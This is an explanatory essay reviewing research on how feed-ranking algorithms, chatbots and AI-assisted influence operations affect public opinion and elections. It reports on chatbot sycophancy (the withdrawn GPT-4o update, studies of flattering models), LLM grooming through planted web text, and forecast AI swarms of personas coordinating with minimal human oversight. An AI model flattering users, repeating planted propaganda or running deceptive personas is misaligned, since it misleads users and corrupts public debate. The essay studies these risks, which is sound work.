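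Social media platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as views, clicks and watch time, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Critics worry that this favours sensational and divisive posts.

It isn't obvious whether a system that ranks social media feeds has ordinary ability. It may well predict what a stranger will click better than any person could, because no person has seen the stranger's last ten thousand clicks. But it also does the job of a newspaper editor, and does it far worse than a competent human, since it can rank a false story above a true one without estimating which is true. Any political influence it has comes from doing the editor's job badly for a very large audience. A quarter of American adults call social media their main source of news, and half get news there at least sometimes.

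### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known test took place during the 2020 American election, in partnership with Meta. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared a random group of consenting users given a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, with users who kept the normal ranking.

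The change made a large difference to what people saw and did. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Uncivil language was less common in their Facebook feeds, where they also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet over the three months of the study, the researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on the issues, or on affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party than the other one.

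Stray and colleagues note that other experiments on Meta's platforms also did not change political attitudes. In these experiments, researchers reduced the number of reshared posts, moved like-minded sources down the feed, and removed political advertisements.

Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the project, did not claim to know the reason. In a statement quoted in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they offered three possible explanations: a few months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, or people also get information elsewhere.

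The comparison group is also a problem, because Facebook's ranking changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking around the election, partly to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views during the period.

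This matters for the finding that the normal feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100. If the emergency changes cut that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, a reduction of 22% instead of 41%. This correction is rough because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently, and it is too large because the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment.

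The emergency changes also make the attitude result less informative, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. The difference between those two might be small even if the normal algorithm did real harm. Still, the result is evidence against the simple view that the algorithm makes people partisan and that turning it off reverses the effect. The effect on attitudes belongs under "none shown".

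### Switching the algorithm on at X

Turning on a feed algorithm may have effects that turning it off does not undo. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test switching in both directions without the company's help. They recruited active American users, asked which feed they already used, and randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

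About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. But switching had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

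Turning off the algorithmic feed changed none of these opinions among people who had started on it. That group was about three times as large, so a small sample can't explain the lack of an effect.

Differences between the feeds may explain this. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, while posts by political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. These people's chronological feeds, which show only accounts the user follows, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. A user who later turned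 the algorithm off would still see posts from those accounts.

This is the best evidence so far that a feed can have a lasting effect, but it is partly indirect. The claim that the changed opinions persist comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study, not from switching the algorithm on and off for one group and asking for their opinions a year later. Chronological users were older, whiter and more educated. Reweighting the sample to remove those differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have differed in temperament, and people who turn off a default feed might react differently to what it shows. Treating the changed opinions as permanent would therefore be unwise. The persistence of new follows is better established, since those accounts stay in the feed until the user removes them.

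It is also unclear how accidental the influence was. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the 2023 data were collected. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. A ranker that optimises only for engagement could produce such a slant by accident if conservative activists wrote the posts that got the most replies. In the 2023 data, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

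### Changing what the algorithm promotes

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only where hostile political posts appeared in the feed, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed on X, sent it to a server and returned it in a new order. A language model gave every political post a point for each of eight kinds of hostile content it contained, such as contempt for the other party, support for partisan violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile.

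The study involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. It lasted ten days, and the extension changed feeds only in the last seven. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%, and participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100. In the other experiment, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, and participants ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that each change was about as large as three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties.

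Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to nothing. But the two experiments used different people and gave mirror-image results, and short surveys inside the feed found similar effects. Few participants could have been answering to please the researchers, because 74% hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. The extension didn't remove any posts, co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University, so a participant who scrolled far enough would still reach the hostile ones.

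The language model in this study had ordinary ability at its task, agreeing with trained human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. People sorting posts by hand would have done as well, but far too slowly to reorder a feed in the three seconds a user waited for it to load. The study is therefore a fairly clear example of an effect that depended on scale.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad while scrolling, but these differences were no longer detectable in the survey at the end. The change in warmth was still there the day after the study, when it was last measured.

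Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects would persist over a longer period and across several platforms. Their experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a desktop computer. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. Two of these ranked constructive posts higher, and one of the two also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third showed people posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth chose posts that a language model predicted both parties would value, and the last added news from 95 credible outlets.

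Taken together, the five rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. All five estimates were in the same direction, but only those for the ranker that moved outrage down and the one that added news were statistically significant individually. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not detectably change.

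The effect is small, and many participants dropped out of the later surveys, though apparently at similar rates in every group. The result is useful mainly because of how long the study ran. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so an effect after four or five months suggests that people don't simply get used to the change. The result doesn't show whether the effect would last if users went back to the old feed.

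The experiment also gives some idea of how much of users' time companies would lose by fixing their feeds. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, so X's own ranking was apparently not the one that kept people there longest. Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds on average, especially with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

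### Why the results differ

The experiments look more contradictory than they are.

| Study | Platform | Length of change | What changed | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | More conservative opinions on current issues |
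| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 7 days | Hostile posts moved down or added | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Up to 6 months | Constructive posts or news promoted | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The length of the experiments doesn't explain much of the difference in their results, since the shortest found an effect and one of the longest found none. The platform may matter more, because X has more political content than Facebook. About a third of the posts participants saw in the three days before Piccardi and colleagues changed anything were political, though the researchers had screened out people who saw hardly any politics.

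I think the results differ mostly because the researchers changed different things. Facebook's chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content, which might make them more hostile, but also less incivility and more posts from moderate friends, which might make them less hostile. These effects could have cancelled out. Moving only the hostile posts avoids that problem. Both studies that turned an algorithm off found no effect, as one would expect if users had already followed what the algorithm recommended.

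A study's results also depend on which outcomes it measures. People rarely change party, but they may not have a firm opinion about a new criminal investigation. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions of that kind but none on partisanship, so they would have found no effect if they had measured only partisanship.

"No effect" in the Meta study means no effect large enough to detect, and for affective polarisation the detection limit was about 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, so the two studies could both be right about the size of the effect, even though they seem to disagree about whether feeds affect polarisation.

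### What happens when everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. A participant's friends still had the old feed, got angry about the same things and talked about them. This seriously limits the experiments' use as evidence about whole societies.

A simple formula shows how large the error could be. Let d be the effect of a new feed on one person when nobody else's changes, and suppose that people also take on a share m of the average change among their friends. If everyone gets the new feed, the total effect is

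effect on everyone = d / (1 − m)

The experiment measures only d. If d is 1.5 degrees and m is 0.5, changing the feed for everyone would have an effect of 3 degrees. If m is 0.8, the effect would be 7.5 degrees. Nobody knows the value of m, and it could be close to zero if people mostly ignore their friends' politics.

Stray and colleagues expect the wider effects to be positive, because less polarised users like and share less polarising posts. They also mention that politicians and journalists tailor what they write to the ranking algorithm, which the formula leaves out. Some of them would presumably write less outrage if it stopped earning attention, but an experiment with a few thousand participants gives politicians no reason to change what they write.

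Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built a simulation using data on how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The model first predicts which accounts' posts each user would see, based on what similar users retweeted and how often each account posts, and then predicts which of those posts the user would retweet. They fitted six parameters to each month's data. In every month except March 2020, when Covid-19 reached Italy, the model fitted the data better than assuming that people would repeat the previous month's behaviour.

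They then simulated three changes. Two were aimed at users' behaviour, one by teaching people in advance to recognise manipulation and the other by reminding them to think about accuracy. Neither had much effect on how separated the audiences of different politicians and outlets were. The third, a chronological feed for everyone, reduced that separation in every month and spread users' attention over more accounts, but led to modestly fewer retweets.

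A survey of individuals could miss such a change, because people might give the same answers as before even though they now had more of their sources in common with their opponents. But the simulation doesn't include beliefs, so it can't show that anybody would think differently as a result. It also takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, and its predictions of separation are only moderately accurate (a correlation of 0.61 with the real values).

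Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, and hidden network effects could probably explain only part of that growth. Even if changing everyone's feed had ten times the effect that Stray and colleagues measured, that would be 0.27 standard deviations, about a quarter of the growth. Polarisation had also been growing for two decades before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Feeds could still have contributed substantially, but they are unlikely to be the main cause.

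### Chatbots that agree with everyone

Chatbots can learn from users' approval much as social media feeds learn from clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI does not seem to have intended the flattery. It later explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

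*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes two ways ordinary chatbot use could affect public opinion. The first is belief reinforcement, where a chatbot that agrees with its user hardens the user's existing views. The second is belief homogenisation, where people who rely on similar models come to express a narrower range of ideas. The researchers argue that both can result from the methods developers use to make models helpful and safe, so a model could pass every safety test on its individual answers and still contribute to these effects.

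A chatbot can reinforce people's opinions without moving the average, because it can tell left-wing and right-wing users alike that they are right. This may make both groups less willing to reconsider. Homogenisation, by contrast, is a correlated influence that pushes everyone towards the same position.

The evidence for reinforcement is mostly about personal life. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better, which gives developers a reason to keep models flattering. This kind of flattery takes no special ability, since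 anyone can tell a friend that the other person was at fault. The experiments measured attitudes immediately after the conversation, so they don't show whether the effects last.

OpenAI published a more alarming figure in October 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to

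800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

That is a lot of people in such a state using one product, but the figure doesn't show how many of them became ill because of ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many mentally ill people among them. To estimate causation, researchers would need to know whether heavy chatbot users develop delusions more often than similar people who use chatbots less, or whether their delusions last longer. The individual cases in which a chatbot encouraged somebody's delusions are tragic and deserve attention, but they don't yet show a shift in the mental health of a population.

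### Words and ideas that become more alike

Writing assistants can influence users' views as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. GPT-3 was at best an ordinary writer, so this result directly supports the claim about ordinary ability. However, the survey came right after the writing, and views about social media in general are probably easy to change.

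Some evidence suggests that using a model can make people's writing more alike even when nobody has given the model an opinion. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers of very short stories ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers thought the stories written with its help were better, particularly those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to use the model, even though its use made the collection less varied. The experiment didn't test whether the writers' stories remained more alike once they stopped using the model.

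Spoken language provides a longer record. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), examined a very large number of academic talks on YouTube. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in the talks after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had edited, and words can also become fashionable without AI. The shift built up over many months, so it may last, but it is only a change in vocabulary and is harmless in itself. It suggests, though, that a chatbot's habits can spread to people's speech, and a habit of framing political questions in a certain way would be much harder to detect.

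### Chatbots as a source of news

How much such habits could affect public opinion depends partly on how many people ask chatbots about public affairs. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, but they mostly used it for other things. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 surveyed people in 48 countries and territories, and 7% said they used AI chatbots for news each week, rising to 15% of those under 25. Far more people got news from television or social media, though chatbot use can change a lot in a year.

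In an audit that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common fault was bad or missing sources, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. A competent person with access to the same articles would presumably have done better, which would put these systems below human level on this task.

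Unrelated mistakes, such as a wrong date for one user and a wrong minister for another, would mostly cancel out. Mistakes would matter more if everyone who asked got the same outdated answer, or if someone had planted the falsehood on purpose. The audit examined the answers but didn't measure whether they changed readers' beliefs, and a reader who checks the original article may never believe the error.

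## Observed influence operations and election interference

An influence operation can publish thousands of articles that nobody reads, and people can read an article without changing their minds. Assessing an operation therefore requires knowing what the operators produced, who saw it, and what changed as a result. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

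The best evidence is on how influence operations use AI to produce content, because AI developers can see what their users ask for. Social media companies can count how many views that content gets, though they don't always share the data. Researchers have rarely compared the beliefs of people who saw an operation's content with those of similar people who didn't.

### Operations that AI developers have caught

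Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can sometimes see an influence operation while its operators are still building it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used Claude and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale. In Category One, the content stayed within one community on one platform. In Category Four, it crossed into other media, such as radio or newspapers. In Category Six, it led to a policy change or a risk of violence. Up to Category Five, the scale measures how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it.

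| Operation | What Claude helped to produce | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily stories and scripts for a radio station | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas and posts in six languages | 3 |
| Supporter of the Awami League in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports under a copied identity and testimony for a UN session | 3 |
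| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish technology firm targeting Malaysia | A system for running about 1,000 fake accounts, and a fake news site | 2 |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Posts, and live chats in the name of a real activist | 2 |
| Kenyan political marketer | Tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

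How far the content spread had little to do with its volume. The French agency published in about 20 languages for audiences on six continents, but most of the articles drew little visible reaction. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had a radio station that broadcast the material on FM every day. The people supplying Russian state media also had existing channels, and at least one piece of their text went on air. But one Telegram post that matched Claude's output had only about 2,000 views, so an established channel doesn't guarantee a large audience.

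Most of the writing required only ordinary ability. The Kenyan marketer had decided on the message before opening Claude and mainly wanted tweets that looked spontaneous. The Bangladeshi operator wanted stories simple enough for villagers with limited literacy. None of the nine operations used Anthropic's most capable models. Some of the programming was harder. The Turkish firm's platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 Malaysian constituencies, and building it would normally take skilled engineers.

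Anthropic found that most of the content reached few real people. This is only partly reassuring, because the company stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and it can't see operators who run free models on their own computers. But it published the most notable cases, so a typical operation may have reached even fewer people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose "sovereignty index" favored Russia. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, including a paper on migration that the site attributed to a professor of food science. The posts typically got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000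 to 20,000 followers each. AI played a small part in this deception, because copying articles doesn't require a language model.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against new data centres in the United States. Many Americans oppose data centres anyway, so it would be hard to separate the network's influence from theirs. Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* reported that an Iranian group had posted on social media about topics including the American presidential candidates, and that most of its posts received few or no likes, shares or comments.

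Leaked documents sometimes show operations that developers haven't caught. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, suggest it was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents may overstate what GoLaxy achieved.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

Studying one operation before and after it adopts AI is a better way to find out what AI adds. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, does this for DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied articles from elsewhere until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite them with a political slant.

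After the operators began using AI, the site published more than twice as many articles per day and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. AI therefore seems to have given the operators more text of roughly the same quality, as one would expect from a system of ordinary ability. But the war in Gaza began less than three weeks after the change, so some of the increase might have happened without AI.

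The study doesn't show how many people DCWeekly influenced, but one of the site's stories reached powerful people. In late 2023 the site carried a false claim that associates of President Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid money. The BBC reported that members of Congress had repeated the claim, and Senator Thom Tillis said some opponents of the aid feared Ukrainians would spend it on yachts. Congress still approved more aid in April 2024. The story reached Congress because a few politicians picked up one article, and the site's thousands of other articles had little to do with it.

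### Text planted for chatbots

DCWeekly looked like a newspaper for human readers, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, seems to be aimed mainly at the software that collects web pages for AI developers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) infer this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* because the network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, is awkward to use and has few human visitors.

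Planted text can reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A developer may include it in the training data for a new model, and planting text for this purpose is often called LLM grooming. The effect takes months to appear but may last as long as the model is in use. A chatbot may also find the text in a live web search. This can happen within hours, but the chatbot may stop using the text once better sources appear.

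In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims in the news, tested whether ten chatbots would repeat Russian propaganda, using 19 false stories from sites linked to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow whom researchers had also connected to DCWeekly. According to *Propaganda rusească se folosește intens de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report on the audit, 152 of the 570 answers repeated the false story as fact and another 29 repeated it with a warning, about 32% in total. A second NewsGuard audit, in 2025, found a similar rate for claims from the Pravda network.

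These rates probably overstate what ordinary users would see, because few people who ask a chatbot about the news are trying to write propaganda. According to Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds*, the 2024 audit included requests to write an article about a false story as well as questions about it. NewsGuard (2026) tested Claude in April 2026 with three prompts for each claim, including one from a persona who wanted to spread disinformation.

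Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to sites in the Pravda network, mostly in answer to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Researchers call this lack of coverage a data void. If data voids explain the results, planted text will rarely change what a chatbot tells people about a well-known subject, but it may work for an obscure claim or one only a few hours old.

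American campaigns now also try to influence chatbots' answers. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) describes a left-wing group's platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. It also cites a survey in which a fifth of voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Two-fifths had already received election details in an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

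### The New Hampshire robocalls

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The calls displayed the phone number of a well-known local Democrat. The state's attorney general estimated that they reached 5,000 to 25,000 voters, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the upper figure. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from a magician, who told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

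Biden won by more than 50,000 votes, so the calls would not have changed the result even if each one had kept one of his supporters at home. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of them. A human impressionist could have recorded the same message, and campaigns have used automatic dialling for decades. Voice cloning mainly made the calls cheaper and easier to produce.

### Romania's annulled election

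The largest disruption among these election cases, in Romania, had little to do with generative AI. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Intelligence documents released that week described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and undeclared payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu.

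The court's ruling mentions the use of AI in the campaign, but the documents mostly describe people and coordinated accounts trying to get TikTok to recommend videos, not machine-written propaganda. The most important AI in the case was probably TikTok's recommendation system, which showed the videos to people who had never looked for Georgescu.

It is also unclear how many votes the campaign won. The documents give numbers of accounts and payments, which are weak evidence of why people voted for a candidate. The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025. Another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round but lost the run-off. A few weeks of TikTok videos can't easily explain that much support. Many Romanians probably already wanted a candidate of this kind, and TikTok may have helped them choose one.

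The annulment was itself a large disruption, because it kept the election from producing a president under its normal rules. The court annulled the election because it thought interference had made the result unfair. This suggests that an operation can do serious damage without changing many votes if the authorities can't tell how many it changed. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election based only on classified intelligence.

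### The fake video of James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. Three research groups linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that the first account to post it was about a month old, and three large accounts with a history of sharing Storm-1516 material reposted it about 12 hours later. The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day. X removed the initial posts and suspended the accounts, but copies were still circulating a week later.

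Chatbots then repeated the claim, as Jessica Brandt describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Nearly a day after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several of them about abuse accusations against Talarico. Three tools passed on the falsehood: Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. None of the pages that AI Overview cited mentioned an accusation.

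No authoritative source had yet rebutted the video, so this was a data void. The speed suggests the chatbots found the claim through live search, because developers don't retrain large models overnight. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident rather than by targeting them. A competent person who checked the cited pages would have noticed they didn't support the claim, so the AI Overview performed below human level on this task.

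Talarico won. That doesn't show that the video had no effect, but the effect was probably small. One post eventually had more than 1.3 million views. Suppose a tenth of those views came from Texan voters, each of whom watched once, and the video turned 5% of them against Talarico:

1,300,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 6,500 votes

That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 8 million votes Texans cast in the 2022 midterms. There is no public figure for how many people received the false answer from a chatbot. Those who did may have been more likely to believe it than people who saw the video on X, since an answer from Google looks more authoritative than a stranger's post.

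### The 2026 midterms as a whole

Domestic campaigns used AI openly and at much greater expense. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million in spending, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans. *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* (Dale, 2026) describes one advertisement in which a lifelike copy of Talarico read out his old tweets and praised them in words he apparently never said. A small, faint label disclosed the use of AI.

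The Democrats won easily on 3 November. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists from both parties said the advertisements hadn't been pivotal or memorable. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought many were too absurd to persuade anyone. These impressions are weak evidence, because the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. But the result fits the earlier finding that political advertising of any kind changes few votes.

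Foreign operations seem to have done little better. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that, according to the analysis company Graphika, three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 bots and more than 150,000 posts on X, aimed at American, Israeli and French audiences. OpenAI reported in October that an Iran-linked campaign had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly about relations between the United States and Iran. The surge in foreign activity that officials had expected around election day did not occur. Some operations may still come to light. Political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that targets have reasons to keep quiet.

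### The warning about AI swarms

All of these operations relied on people to direct them. In a 2026 *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues warn about malicious AI swarms, which could largely run themselves. By their definition, the personas in such a swarm keep lasting identities, remember past exchanges and coordinate with minimal human oversight. The personas also vary their tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses, and can work across several platforms.

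Older bots mostly repeated the same message on a schedule, which made them easy to spot. The personas in an AI swarm could each write differently and post at irregular times. They could join a local parents' group and talk about schools for months before expressing doubts about an election. They could also test many versions of a message and copy whichever got the best response.

No single persona would have to be especially persuasive. According to the paper, people often update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. If 30 apparently unrelated neighbours express the same doubt, a reader may count 30 independent opinions when they all come from one source. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. It is a form of correlated influence, and in a crowd with closely spaced thresholds it could also make people think that enough others are ready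 to act.

The paper also describes swarms that harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, and swarms that spread doubt about courts or electoral commissions until people accept a postponed election. Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms to depend on how platforms rank content, and they mention that people may respond by relying more on professional journalism. They doubt that friendly swarms could simply cancel out hostile ones, because honest campaigners can't impersonate people and because feeds often reward outrage.

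The warning about AI swarms is still mostly a forecast. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, a summary from a co-author's university, calls full-scale swarms theoretical. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people providing strategy, local knowledge and credibility while AI provides translation, variety and volume.

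The closest real case may be the Iranian opposition network in Anthropic's report. Its members used a shared AI agent with long-term memory files, coordinated posts for different audiences and worked on several platforms. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. But a committee approved the work, and Anthropic doesn't report that the agent adapted to reactions in real time. The Bangladeshi operation needed less supervision but was less adaptive. It wrote in fixed batches and scheduled its videos a month or more ahead.

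Good coordination also doesn't guarantee an audience. The French agency had more than 250 fake accounts commenting on its articles but attracted few real readers. A swarm that joined existing communities might do better than accounts that mostly talk to one another, but nobody has shown this outside simulations and small experiments.

In Africa, which the October paper examines in detail, an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 countries surveyed. This limits how many people a swarm can reach directly, but those online include many journalists, officials and teachers, who may repeat what they read to people who aren't. Radio presenters could broadcast a rumour from X without naming the source, and election monitors could mistake posts from a few thousand fake accounts for public opinion.

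### The argument that demand is the limit

*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, gives the sceptics' general explanation for why so many operations fail. It responds to fears that generative AI will produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader.

They argue that more misinformation won't make much difference, because the internet already contains far more than anyone reads. Most people see little of it, and a small group of strongly partisan or distrustful people seek out most of what gets read, so doubling the supply would mostly give that group more to choose from. For example, a study of Twitter during the 2016 election by Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources.

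Higher-quality misinformation might not be more effective either. Forgers have had photo-editing software for decades, yet much successful misinformation is crude, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Its audience often wants to believe it and doesn't look closely. Reliable news organisations can also use AI to improve their work. A campaign that tailors its messages still has to reach the right person with each one, and experiments have found that tailored messages are barely more persuasive than generic ones.

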